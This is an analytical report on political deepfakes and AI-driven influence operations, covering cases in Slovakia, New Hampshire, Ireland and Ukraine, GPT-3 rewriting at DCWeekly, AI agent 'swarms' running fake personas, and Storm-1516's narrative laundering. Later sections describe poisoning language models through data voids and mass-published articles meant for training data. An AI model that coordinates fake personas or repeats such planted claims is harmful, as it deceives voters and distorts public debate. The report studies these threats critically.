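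Purdue University runs the public Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) introduced in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*. Its staff record who shared each fake, whether they presented it as real, how many people responded and whether news reports linked it to any harm. They began with images and videos, mainly from the United States, and left out audio-only recordings, although two of the most discussed cases, in Slovakia and New Hampshire, depended on fake voices.

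Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, sorted 70 items from the database that concerned the 2024 US presidential election:

| | Flattering to the person shown | Hostile to the person shown |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Unrealistic | 43.5% | 34.8% |

Only about eight of the 70 were realistic attacks, the kind most people mean by a political deepfake. Many of the rest were closer to cartoons. Several showed P'Nut, a squirrel popular with Donald Trump's supporters, which officials had euthanised. The makers of realistic attacks were no more likely to use new AI tools than traditional editing.

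The timing also differed from what the two law professors had feared. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) collected 231 deepfakes from May to December 2024. Of these, 149 appeared on six days between 14 and 20 August, and no day close to the vote had an unusually high number. The researchers found that such spikes tended to come before major campaign events, and the Democratic convention did follow. But on 13 August, X had given paying users a new image generator with few restrictions, which could explain the timing at least as well.

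### How many people see them

These lists contain only fakes that somebody noticed, so they can't show how common deepfakes are among everything people see. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote and ran a detector on all of them. It flagged 5.86% as AI-generated. In a test on posts whose origin the team had checked by hand, the detector caught 78% of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the real images.

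On X, deepfakes made up 7.9% of the image posts but received only 0.52% of the views. The average deepfake therefore got about a sixteenth as many views as an ordinary image. Politically harmful ones, such as those attacking a candidate or alleging a conspiracy, accounted for 0.12% of views. The accounts that posted the most deepfakes generally had small followings.

Realistic images that resembled news photographs were an exception. They were relatively rare but got more views than most of the other political categories. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from a few credible fabrications rather than a large number of fakes. They studied only still images, so it is unclear how far this applies to video. They also left out accounts with fewer than 100 followers, which would exclude many new fake personas.

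There are signs that political deepfakes have become more common since then. *Political Deepfakes Are Growing in Influence* (Schonauer, 2026) reports that Purdue's researchers had catalogued more than 1,000 English-language posts with fake political images or videos between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) summarises a study by the fact-checkers at Agência Lupa and the university FAAP, which found at least 40 AI-generated political items that went viral in Brazil between February and June 2026, before the official campaign had begun. Detection tools often failed to identify these items. But the totals don't give a reliable growth rate, because each team uses its own rules for what to include and people who search harder find more.

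### The Slovak recording

The most often cited case is a video that appeared two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. It showed still pictures of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist, while their voices seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The sound was so poor that the maker had added subtitles.

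Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how it spread on 28 September:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| After 10:00 | Someone creates the video file |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwards it on Telegram from a hidden account |
| About 15:00 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| 15:45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start work |
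| About 16:00 | Police warn the public about fake recordings |
| Shortly before 22:00 | AFP publishes its finding that the conversation is fake, and Facebook labels the video the same day |

An AFP fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000 views, about half of them from Marček's posts, so the recording spread mainly through real politicians posting under their own names. Nobody has identified who made it. On the same morning, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of interfering in the election, but Slovak officials could not prove that the accusation and the recording were connected.

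Robert Fico's party, Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won by about 23% to 18%. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) presents the fake as having swung the result, which would have required a very large effect. About 3 million people voted, so the gap was around 150,000 votes. To create that gap by moving people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, the recording would have had to convert about 75,000 voters, or three for every four recorded views. The view count misses chain emails and private chats, but it also includes repeat views and people who would never have voted for Šimečka.

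Supporters of the theory also point out that Šimečka led in the exit polls. But people answer exit polls after voting, so the polls would already reflect any votes the recording had changed. In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), De Nadal and Jančárik offer the simpler explanation that Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and were less willing to talk to them.

De Nadal and Jančárik also note that only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election and that over half believed claims about election manipulation. This made the recording easier to believe but also left fewer people to persuade. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Tomáš Valášek, a vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, said his party's analysis showed it doing better than Smer among voters who decided in the last days. He had no obvious reason to play down an attack on his own party.

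### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a call in which a deepfake of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a street magician to make the recording. The magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. Kramer then had a vendor place more than 9,500 calls with a Democratic activist's home number as the caller ID (Cooley, 2024).

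News of the calls broke the next day, before polls opened. Nobody has measured how many people stayed at home because of them. Kramer denied that the calls had reduced turnout and noted that Biden had won easily as a write-in candidate (Fortune, 2024). Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that many people believed the president was personally calling to tell them not to vote.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million, much more than the recording had cost, for the false caller ID and not for the AI voice (*Forfeiture Order*, 2024). A jury later acquitted him of all criminal charges (New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025), but a federal court ruled against him by default in a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters. Such penalties may deter an American consultant, but an anonymous operator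 abroad has little reason to fear them.

### A better fake in Ireland

The Slovak video sounded bad and the American call was implausible, so neither shows what a really convincing fake could do. An Irish case from October 2025 comes closer. Three days before the presidential election, an account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake bulletin from the national broadcaster. It announced that Catherine Connolly, the eventual winner, had withdrawn and that the election had been cancelled.

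Most of the 43 AI-generated election posts in ISD's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025) were low quality, but this one had the right graphics and studio set, and pronounced the names correctly. In *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*, Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told RTÉ that it seemed real enough for him to check the broadcaster's website and other news sites, none of which carried the story.

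The video drew tens of thousands of views on Facebook (Trinity College Dublin) before Meta removed it within hours. The Electoral Commission had reported it through a channel agreed in advance with the platforms. Connolly won by a landslide, and turnout was 45.8%, slightly higher than at the previous presidential election (International IDEA). These figures show no sign of a large effect, though a few people may have stayed at home. The video's realism did not help it last, because news that important would have been on every other channel too.

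### Fakes in wartime

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers posted a deepfake video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. In it, President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. His head looked too big for his body and his voice sounded wrong. The Ukrainian authorities had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear, and Zelensky rejected it in a real video the same day. No Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

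The hackers distributed their video through a channel that people trusted, which they had taken over. It failed because it was crude, Ukrainians expected it, and the man it showed was able to respond. An attacker today could easily make a more realistic video. The other two obstacles depend on whether the public has been prepared and whether the real leader can still reach them, which could be difficult if an attack had also cut communications.

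Invented scenes of fighting can attract much larger audiences. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most-watched fake videos had more than 100 million views between them, about a thousand times as many as the Slovak recording. People around the world want to see what is happening in a war, and few can check a street in Tehran or Tel Aviv for themselves. But we can't tell from the number of views how many people believed the videos, or whether those who did would have supported a different policy without them.

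### Operation Overload

Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, takes genuine footage of academics and officials and replaces the sound with cloned voices, so that respected people seem to support its message. In one video, a lecturer at the University of Montpellier appeared to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party AfD. In the original, she was talking about a prize for her research.

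The operators also send their fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers and ask them to investigate. This wastes the fact-checkers' time, and any article they publish brings the fake to new readers. CheckFirst and Reset Tech, two organisations that track the campaign, counted 587 pieces of content between September 2024 and May 2025, up from 230 in the year to June 2024. They attributed much of the increase to AI tools.

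This approach depends less on any single fake surviving, since the operators can publish another the next day. Like a persona network, it relies on volume, but it borrows the reputations of real people instead of building up invented personas. Storm-1516, another Russian operation, also combines fabricated videos with accounts and websites that spread them.

### Why creators make AI obvious

Most political uses of AI involve much less concealment. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. Those in Taiwan were mostly "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India, the team also spoke to influencers, consultants and advertisers who made the content.

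The Indian creators often wanted viewers to notice the AI. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had deliberately made one image of a candidate look like a cartoon, because people who understood the message "do not care whether the image is real". Other campaigns dubbed candidates' speeches into several languages with the candidates' permission. A hidden, hostile fake could lead to a defamation case and ruin an influencer whose income depended on being known and trusted.

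Daepp and colleagues argue that the word "deepfake" led defenders to prepare for the wrong problem. In Taiwan, fact-checkers held training sessions on spotting AI-generated media, and in India news organisations set up deepfake analysis units. These efforts helped against deceptive videos, but a detector also flags a harmless cartoon or an authorised translation. Defenders paid less attention to AI that helps teams running persona networks write many versions of the same post or work in languages they don't speak. Ethan Tu, who founded the Taiwanese forum PTT, described suspicious accounts that argued there while also arguing in English in the United States, faster and more fluently than he thought real Taiwanese users could.

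Kapoor and Narayanan think political deepfakes are scarce because partisans already have all the misinformation they want, so a larger supply changes little. Daepp and colleagues put more weight on the risk to the creator's reputation and freedom. Their explanation fits local influencers well but is a weaker fit for foreign operators, who can discard an account and start again. Yet only four of the fifteen operations that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed may have used realistic fakes, although the companies could have missed some.

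The interview evidence is limited because people who make propaganda have good reason to tell researchers that they avoid deception, and because the team did not interview any creators in Taiwan.

### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Nieman Lab reported in November 2026, citing the journalism institute Poynter, that American campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The total includes adverts that only used AI to replace stock footage as well as those that fabricated footage of an opponent speaking.

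One video appeared to show James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading social media posts he had written years earlier. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in the corner, according to The American Prospect (2026). In October 2025, the Republican party's Senate campaign committee reportedly posted a fake video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, on its own X account (AI Incident Database).

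Such adverts can be deepfakes, but they are not influence operations, because the sponsor doesn't hide. A viewer who knows that a video of Talarico comes from his opponents can treat it with suspicion. Journalists can ask the sponsor to justify it, Talarico can reply, and a court or regulator knows whom to pursue. None of this is possible with a fake persona until someone finds out who runs it. But viewers who know the sponsor may still not know that the footage is fake. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% carried no disclosure of this.

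The campaigns paid the $187 million to get attention. At the cheaper budget of $264 per one-minute video, that money would cover about 700,000 videos, far more than anyone made. Covert operators can generate the same footage for the same price, but they find it harder to buy that much advertising without revealing who they are.

### Sexual deepfakes of politicians

A sexual deepfake can harm its target even when every viewer knows it is fake. The purpose is often to humiliate, and an "AI-generated" label does not undo the humiliation. The Alan Turing Institute reports in written evidence to the UK Parliament that several British politicians felt distressed and "sick" after discovering such clips of themselves. It warns that further cases could make women less willing to stand for office. The Munich Security Conference also describes people using fakes to harass women and push them out of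 public life.

Sexual deepfakes spread widely in Taiwan and India, while deceptive political ones remained rare. Daepp and colleagues attribute the difference to the makers' incentives. People who make sexual deepfakes usually work anonymously, often where the law is unclear or unenforced, and they have no political reputation to lose. Taiwan did arrest a YouTuber in 2021 for selling pornographic deepfakes of politicians and other public figures, and people there still talked about the case during the 2024 election.

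The evidence for the wider political harm comes mainly from what targets and experts say, so we don't know how many women have left politics or decided not to enter it because of these fakes. Election studies would probably miss this loss, since women who never stand don't appear on the ballot. Fake personas can also threaten and insult a candidate, but deepfakes add a form of abuse that text can't easily reproduce.

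### A fake that only has to work once

People who worry most about deepfakes can accept nearly all the evidence above. Their argument is that an attacker needs only one success, perhaps a few hours before a close vote or during a military crisis. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cheap video makes it easier to keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

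The record so far also offers limited reassurance. Even if none of the 39 deceptive cases Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed changed an election, each attempt could have had about a 7% chance of success, since 39 failures in a row would still have a 5% probability at that rate. Ten more attempts would then be slightly more likely than not to succeed at least once. The real rate for an ordinary fake is probably far lower, because most of the 39 were not well-timed attacks on a close race. That also means the cases provide little evidence about the fakes that worry people most.

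Daepp and colleagues found that deceptive fakes tended to appear at such moments, including the silence period before a vote and border skirmishes. According to RTÉ's report, the Connolly video could have had a serious impact if its content had been different, the response slower and the release later.

But releasing a fake late also leaves it less time to spread. The Slovak recording had almost two days and the help of two well-known politicians, and still reached too few people to explain the result. A fake released on the morning of the vote would have to spread much faster, and the race would have to be close enough for a few thousand votes to matter. The attacker would also have to know in advance that the race would be that close.

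A military crisis removes some of these obstacles, since a fake might need to deceive only a handful of people. But those people have radar, satellites and telephones, and would want confirmation before acting on a video. The greater risk may be that, while officials are still checking, a fake panics the public, or panics financial markets as the false Pentagon photograph did.

A dangerous mistake doesn't require a deepfake either. Shortly before Taiwan's 2024 election, a mistranslated government alert warned in English of a missile when China had launched a satellite. The government had issued the alert itself, so no one needed to forge a trusted source. Operators then exploited the confusion by using large numbers of accounts to publish flurries of AI-varied posts that tried to shape how people understood the event.

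## What language models and AI agents change

The AI-varied posts in Taiwan show that operators already use language models, but not how much the models help them. To measure that, researchers need an operation that switched to a model on a known date. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied one such operation, DCWeekly, in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*. The Russian-linked website posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists, and its ordinary articles mainly provided cover for planted stories, such as a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

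### Before and after at DCWeekly

Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. We know this because they published some of the model's notes by mistake. One note described the article as favouring Republicans and Trump. Others contained scores for the importance of news stories, so the operators apparently used AI to choose stories as well.

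Wack, Ehrett and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in the baseline period. The operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid overstating the increase.

To measure the range of topics, they had software estimate what share p of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the article's entropy,

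H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when an article covers one topic and rises as it spreads more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Strictly, this shows that a typical article mixed more topics, which is not quite the same as the site covering more of them. Another test is easier to interpret. A classifier scored how clearly each article mentioned a subject, from 0 to 1. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel did not fully explain either increase.

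The rewritten articles were no more persuasive than the copied ones. In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the site switched from copying articles to rewriting them. Both kinds made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The copied articles did slightly better, but that difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible either way.

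This is a better result for GPT-3 than it may seem, because people had written the copied articles. But the operators may have changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing, and the researchers did not measure how many people read the extra articles. *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), also found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, whereas researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated.

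### The AI swarm argument

DCWeekly's operators used a model mainly to write and select articles. Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues think the greater danger comes when models also run the accounts. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's responses, work across platforms and need little human oversight.

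The Internet Research Agency's tweets mostly reached a small group of users and had no detectable effect on their opinions. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human staff, who are expensive and can try only so many approaches. They argue that AI agents could remove those limits, allowing an operator to place believable personas in many communities at once and make the same view seem common in all of them. People who took the personas for independent individuals might then shift their own opinions towards the apparent majority.

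Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms, governments and users respond. The evidence is stronger for some of the abilities they describe than for others.

### Lasting identities

Agents can already keep fake personas running for months. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes a September 2026 New York Times report on campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel. The operators used hundreds of agents, built on openly available Chinese models, to create accounts, publish posts and coordinate activity on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The Iranian personas posed as ordinary people in American cities, criticised Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers and were active during the first half of the year.

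Follower counts are only a rough guide to reach, since some followers may be fake and others may never see a post. In one of the Israeli campaigns, a company used an open model to control thousands of accounts that interacted with posts about the upcoming national elections. The company described this as a safety experiment. Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts.

Documents leaked from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a more elaborate system. According to Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast (2025), this "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates resilient personas. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company seems to have used generative AI for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. But GoLaxy has reason to overstate what its product can do, and internal documents can't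 show how real users responded. The profiles may also add little, since tailoring arguments to each person gained only 0.4 points in the British chat experiments.

It is less clear how much staff time these networks still need. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, and found that the model still needed substantial human direction to run an influence operation. Newer models may need less. Staff time affects the cost comparison because one manager's wages made up most of the cheaper persona network's budget.

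### Varied text

Repeating a claim makes it seem truer, so operators have often posted the same message from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls this tactic "CopyPasta". A language model can reword the message each time, which makes the posts look like the views of separate people.

However, agents with a shared goal can write very similar posts. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a simulated social network of 50 agents, all running on the same Llama model. Ten campaigned for a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. The researchers scored how close pairs of posts were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The campaigners' posts averaged about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary users.

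The campaigners' posts were worded differently, but their shared message was still recognizable. Some similarity is unavoidable when ten accounts promote the same candidate, and an operator could use several models to get more variety. Antonakaki and Ioannidis relied on the same weakness to find invented campaigns by comparing the meanings of Telegram posts.

### Coordination without scripts

Orlando and colleagues also varied how much the ten campaigners knew about each other. In one version, the campaigners knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised version, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and agreed on tactics.

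| What the campaigners had | Share of their re-shares that went to each other | Re-shares per post by ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| A shared goal | 82% | 0.75 |
| A shared goal and a list of teammates | 96% | 1.02 |
| The same, plus regular planning | 94% | 1.19 |

Knowing who their teammates were led the agents to support each other about as much as regular planning did. But the agents may have coordinated less independently than it appears. Orlando and colleagues write that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordination, yet their appendix says the prompt that named the teammates included "explicit instructions for coordination". The researchers also ran each version only three times.

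Better coordination increased re-shares but not comments or audience diversity. It could also make a real network easier to catch, because accounts that direct 96% of their re-shares to each other form the kind of dense cluster that coordination detectors are designed to find.

The main weakness is that the audience consisted of language models, whose reactions may differ from those of people. Larger simulations don't solve this. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. Three of them also worked on the swarm paper. They measure a campaign's success as

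lift = shift towards its goal with the campaign − shift without it

but a rule they choose in advance determines how far each post can move a simulated reader. As Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge, the result does not estimate persuasion in the real world. Such simulations are more useful for giving platforms invented campaigns on which to test their detectors.

### Constant testing

Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to improve by experiment, publishing many versions of a message and copying the most successful ones. They suggest that agents could run thousands of experiments an hour. Agents can write the versions that fast, but they still have to wait for people to respond.

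Suppose that one post in ten gets a response and that a better version would raise this to 12%. By a standard rule of thumb, an operator who wants to detect the difference reliably needs about

16 × 0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,900

posts of each version, where 0.11 is the average response rate and 0.02 is the difference between the two. A network of 1,000 personas that each post five times a day would take about a day and a half to compare two versions. That is fast enough to help in a campaign lasting months, but nowhere near thousands of experiments an hour. Larger differences would show up sooner, and counting views as well as responses would provide more data.

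The network would also learn which posts get responses, and these may not be the ones that change minds. Hackenburg and colleagues could train a model to be more persuasive because their participants stated their opinions before and after each chat. An operator on social media rarely gets such clear feedback.

### Fewer posts and more pictures

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, although we might expect operators to publish more if AI makes posts nearly free. The firm, a US government contractor, trained software to recognise accounts that persistently promote either country while hiding their affiliation or automation. It found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country throughout the period.

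The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts went from a median of two languages to six. Two Six Technologies concludes that operators are probably using AI to improve their content rather than to produce more of it.

Other explanations are possible. The accounts also began to behave more like people, so operators may have cut volume mainly to avoid removal. Some activity may also have moved to accounts the firm did not count. The firm left out accounts created to spread a single story and those that discuss only another country's politics, which would exclude a Russian version of the Iranian network. Its software misses about 17% of the accounts it is meant to find, and could miss more as fake accounts come to resemble real ones.

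Very large networks also remain on X. The platform took down one with 200,000 accounts, according to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

Even if operators now prefer quality, most have not gained an audience from it. The typical account received one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts received 17 to 22 responses per post, at least 50 times the typical rate. They published far more original material than the rest, but they also had tens of thousands of followers, which could explain most of the difference in responses. Some of the responses came from other fake accounts.

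A contractor in this field has a commercial interest in portraying foreign operators as increasingly sophisticated, so its explanation of the changes warrants caution. There is less reason to doubt the low response rates, which make the operators look weak.

### How Storm-1516 combines the tactics

DCWeekly belonged to an operation that Microsoft later named Storm-1516. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, links the operation to Russian military intelligence and former employees of Prigozhin's troll factory. The operation was still active in September 2026, when it targeted the Baltic states, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026).

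The operators first post a false story online, often with a video or document as supposed proof. They then pass it through sources that seem increasingly trustworthy, such as a fake news site and paid influencers. If this works, real people start repeating the story without knowing where it came from. Researchers call this process narrative laundering.

The proof can be synthetic, staged or forged, so a realistic deepfake is only one option. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, lists AI personas and forged documents among the operation's methods. Meduza describes a fake BBC report claiming that a stolen Cézanne had appeared in Zelensky's office. A Lawfare analysis describes a staged video of masked men in uniform that was aimed at Trump's supporters and gave viewers no clue to where it was made.

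*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) measured how far such stories spread. The researchers studied 11 false stories, released between July 2023 and December 2024, about luxuries that Zelensky or his wife had supposedly bought, including yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had previously mentioned these items alongside Zelensky, so the researchers could track each story by counting posts and searches containing its keywords. They compared each week's counts with those from the four weeks before the story's release.

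| Average across the 11 stories | Four weeks before | Week of release | Following week |
|---|---|---|---|
| X posts about the Zelenskys that contained the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| X posts about the Zelenskys that suggested corruption | 10.2% | 17.0% | 9.6% |
| Google searches for the Zelenskys that contained the story's keywords | 0.1% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

In an average week, about 525,000 posts on X mentioned the Zelenskys, so 7.6% would be roughly 40,000 posts. Fact-checkers responded to nearly every story, often quickly, but posts supporting the corruption claims outnumbered posts rebutting them by more than 27 to one.

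Because the keywords were so unusual, the stories almost certainly caused the rise in posts containing them. Their effect on talk of corruption is less certain, since other news could have coincided with some releases. Some people who posted about a Bugatti may have been mocking the story, and some who searched for it may have wanted to check it. Investigators are also more likely to notice stories that spread, so the 11 stories may have spread more than the operation's average story.

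Fake personas seem to have done little to spread the operation's stories. Warren and colleagues cite the French agency VIGINUM, which analyzed 77 of them. The operators sometimes used a single fake account to publish a story, but they relied mainly on paid influencers to spread it, and VIGINUM found no widespread use of bot networks. NewsGuard, however, lists bot accounts among the operation's methods, perhaps because its methods have changed over time. When Warren and colleagues excluded the accounts with the fewest followers, which are more likely to be bots, the effects on X were similar or larger.

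One pro-Trump influencer said a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud, according to a CNN report that Warren and colleagues cite. For the same money, an operator could buy phone verifications for about 1,000 X accounts, but those accounts would start with no followers.

### Tactics and bottlenecks

In an operation like this, a fake persona and a deepfake are parts of the same process, so asking which step limits the operator can be more useful than asking which of the two is more dangerous. The operator needs something to publish, an identity to publish it under, an audience, and a message that affects that audience. Improving one of these may achieve little if another is missing.

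DCWeekly's operators began publishing 2.4 times as many articles. If each article still got as many readers, they would persuade 2.4 times as many people. But if the site's total readership stayed the same, each article would get about 42% as many readers as before, and the operators would persuade no more people.

AI has made text and video cheap to produce, and agents are reducing the work of running accounts. For most operators, the main constraint is now reaching an audience. Storm-1516 pays influencers to reach their followers, while the Iranian operators that OpenAI exposed found readers by pitching articles to editors. An operator with a realistic deepfake still needs an audience, as does one with 1,000 new personas, and using the personas to spread the deepfake doesn't help if nobody follows them.

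Some uses of fake personas need hardly any audience. An agent can chat privately with an activist's contacts, as fake personas did in the MEK-aligned operation. The main limit on this tactic used to be the hours a person could spend talking. Schroeder and colleagues also warn of swarms that harass a politician or journalist with abuse that adapts to the target's replies. The target might withdraw from public life even if nobody else read the messages. Agents help much more with these uses than with a fake video of a public event, which has to spread widely before someone debunks it.

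The bottleneck also affects which defences are likely to work. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan continuously for coordinated accounts and let outsiders audit the results. That could expose a swarm, but it would do little about a real influencer who takes money to post a false story.

AI search tools may give operators another way to reach people. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The video had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who asks these tools about a candidate could read such claims without seeing the operation's accounts.

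GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on contested topics that mainstream media had barely covered. Each model gave 128 answers, and about 70% of them repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. The researchers deliberately chose topics on which the models were vulnerable, so the rate for everyday questions is probably much lower.

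Publishing in volume could become more valuable if machines are the main readers. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that some pro-Kremlin sites already publish huge numbers of articles mainly so that AI developers will collect them as training data. A site like DCWeekly could serve this purpose without any human readers, and a realistic video might offer no advantage over plain text.

### Whether more output changes opinion

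In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns but questions whether they affect public opinion. Her doubt is reasonable, since GPT-3 helped DCWeekly produce more articles without making them more persuasive, and most of the accounts that Two Six Technologies studied get almost no response. Thomas Rid of Johns Hopkins University argued on a Lawfare podcast that fear of influence operations is self-reinforcing. If governments believe that such operations are powerful, contractors have more reason to sell them.

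Warren and colleagues reply that the studies of the Internet Research Agency measured only direct exposure, so they could miss much of the influence of a story that changes what everyone discusses.

They also argue that an operation can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs. Politicians judge what their supporters care about partly from public discussion, and earlier research on Twitter found that legislators were more likely to follow the public's agenda than to set it. Linvill told Dean Jackson of Tech Policy Press that changing the conversation can sometimes be as powerful as changing someone's mind. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, linked to the yacht story while arguing against funding for Ukraine.

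This reply is convincing about the effect on online conversation, but the link to policy is still mostly a theory. Greene might have opposed the funding anyway. The extra talk of corruption also faded within a week of each story's release. Over the 18 months, the 11 stories raised corruption's share of posts about the Zelenskys only from about 10% to 11%. The operation released roughly one false story a week on various subjects, so its total effect may have been larger, but Warren and colleagues did not measure the effect of the other stories.

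Schroeder and colleagues reply instead that the Internet Research Agency's results reflect the limits of human staff, and so are no guide to what agents will achieve. That is reasonable, but it leaves their own prediction untested. The best evidence that a recent operation changed public conversation comes from Storm-1516, which mainly paid real people to spread a small number of stories. Researchers have measured how the Internet Research Agency affected real people's opinions, but no published study seems to have done the same for an agent-run network.
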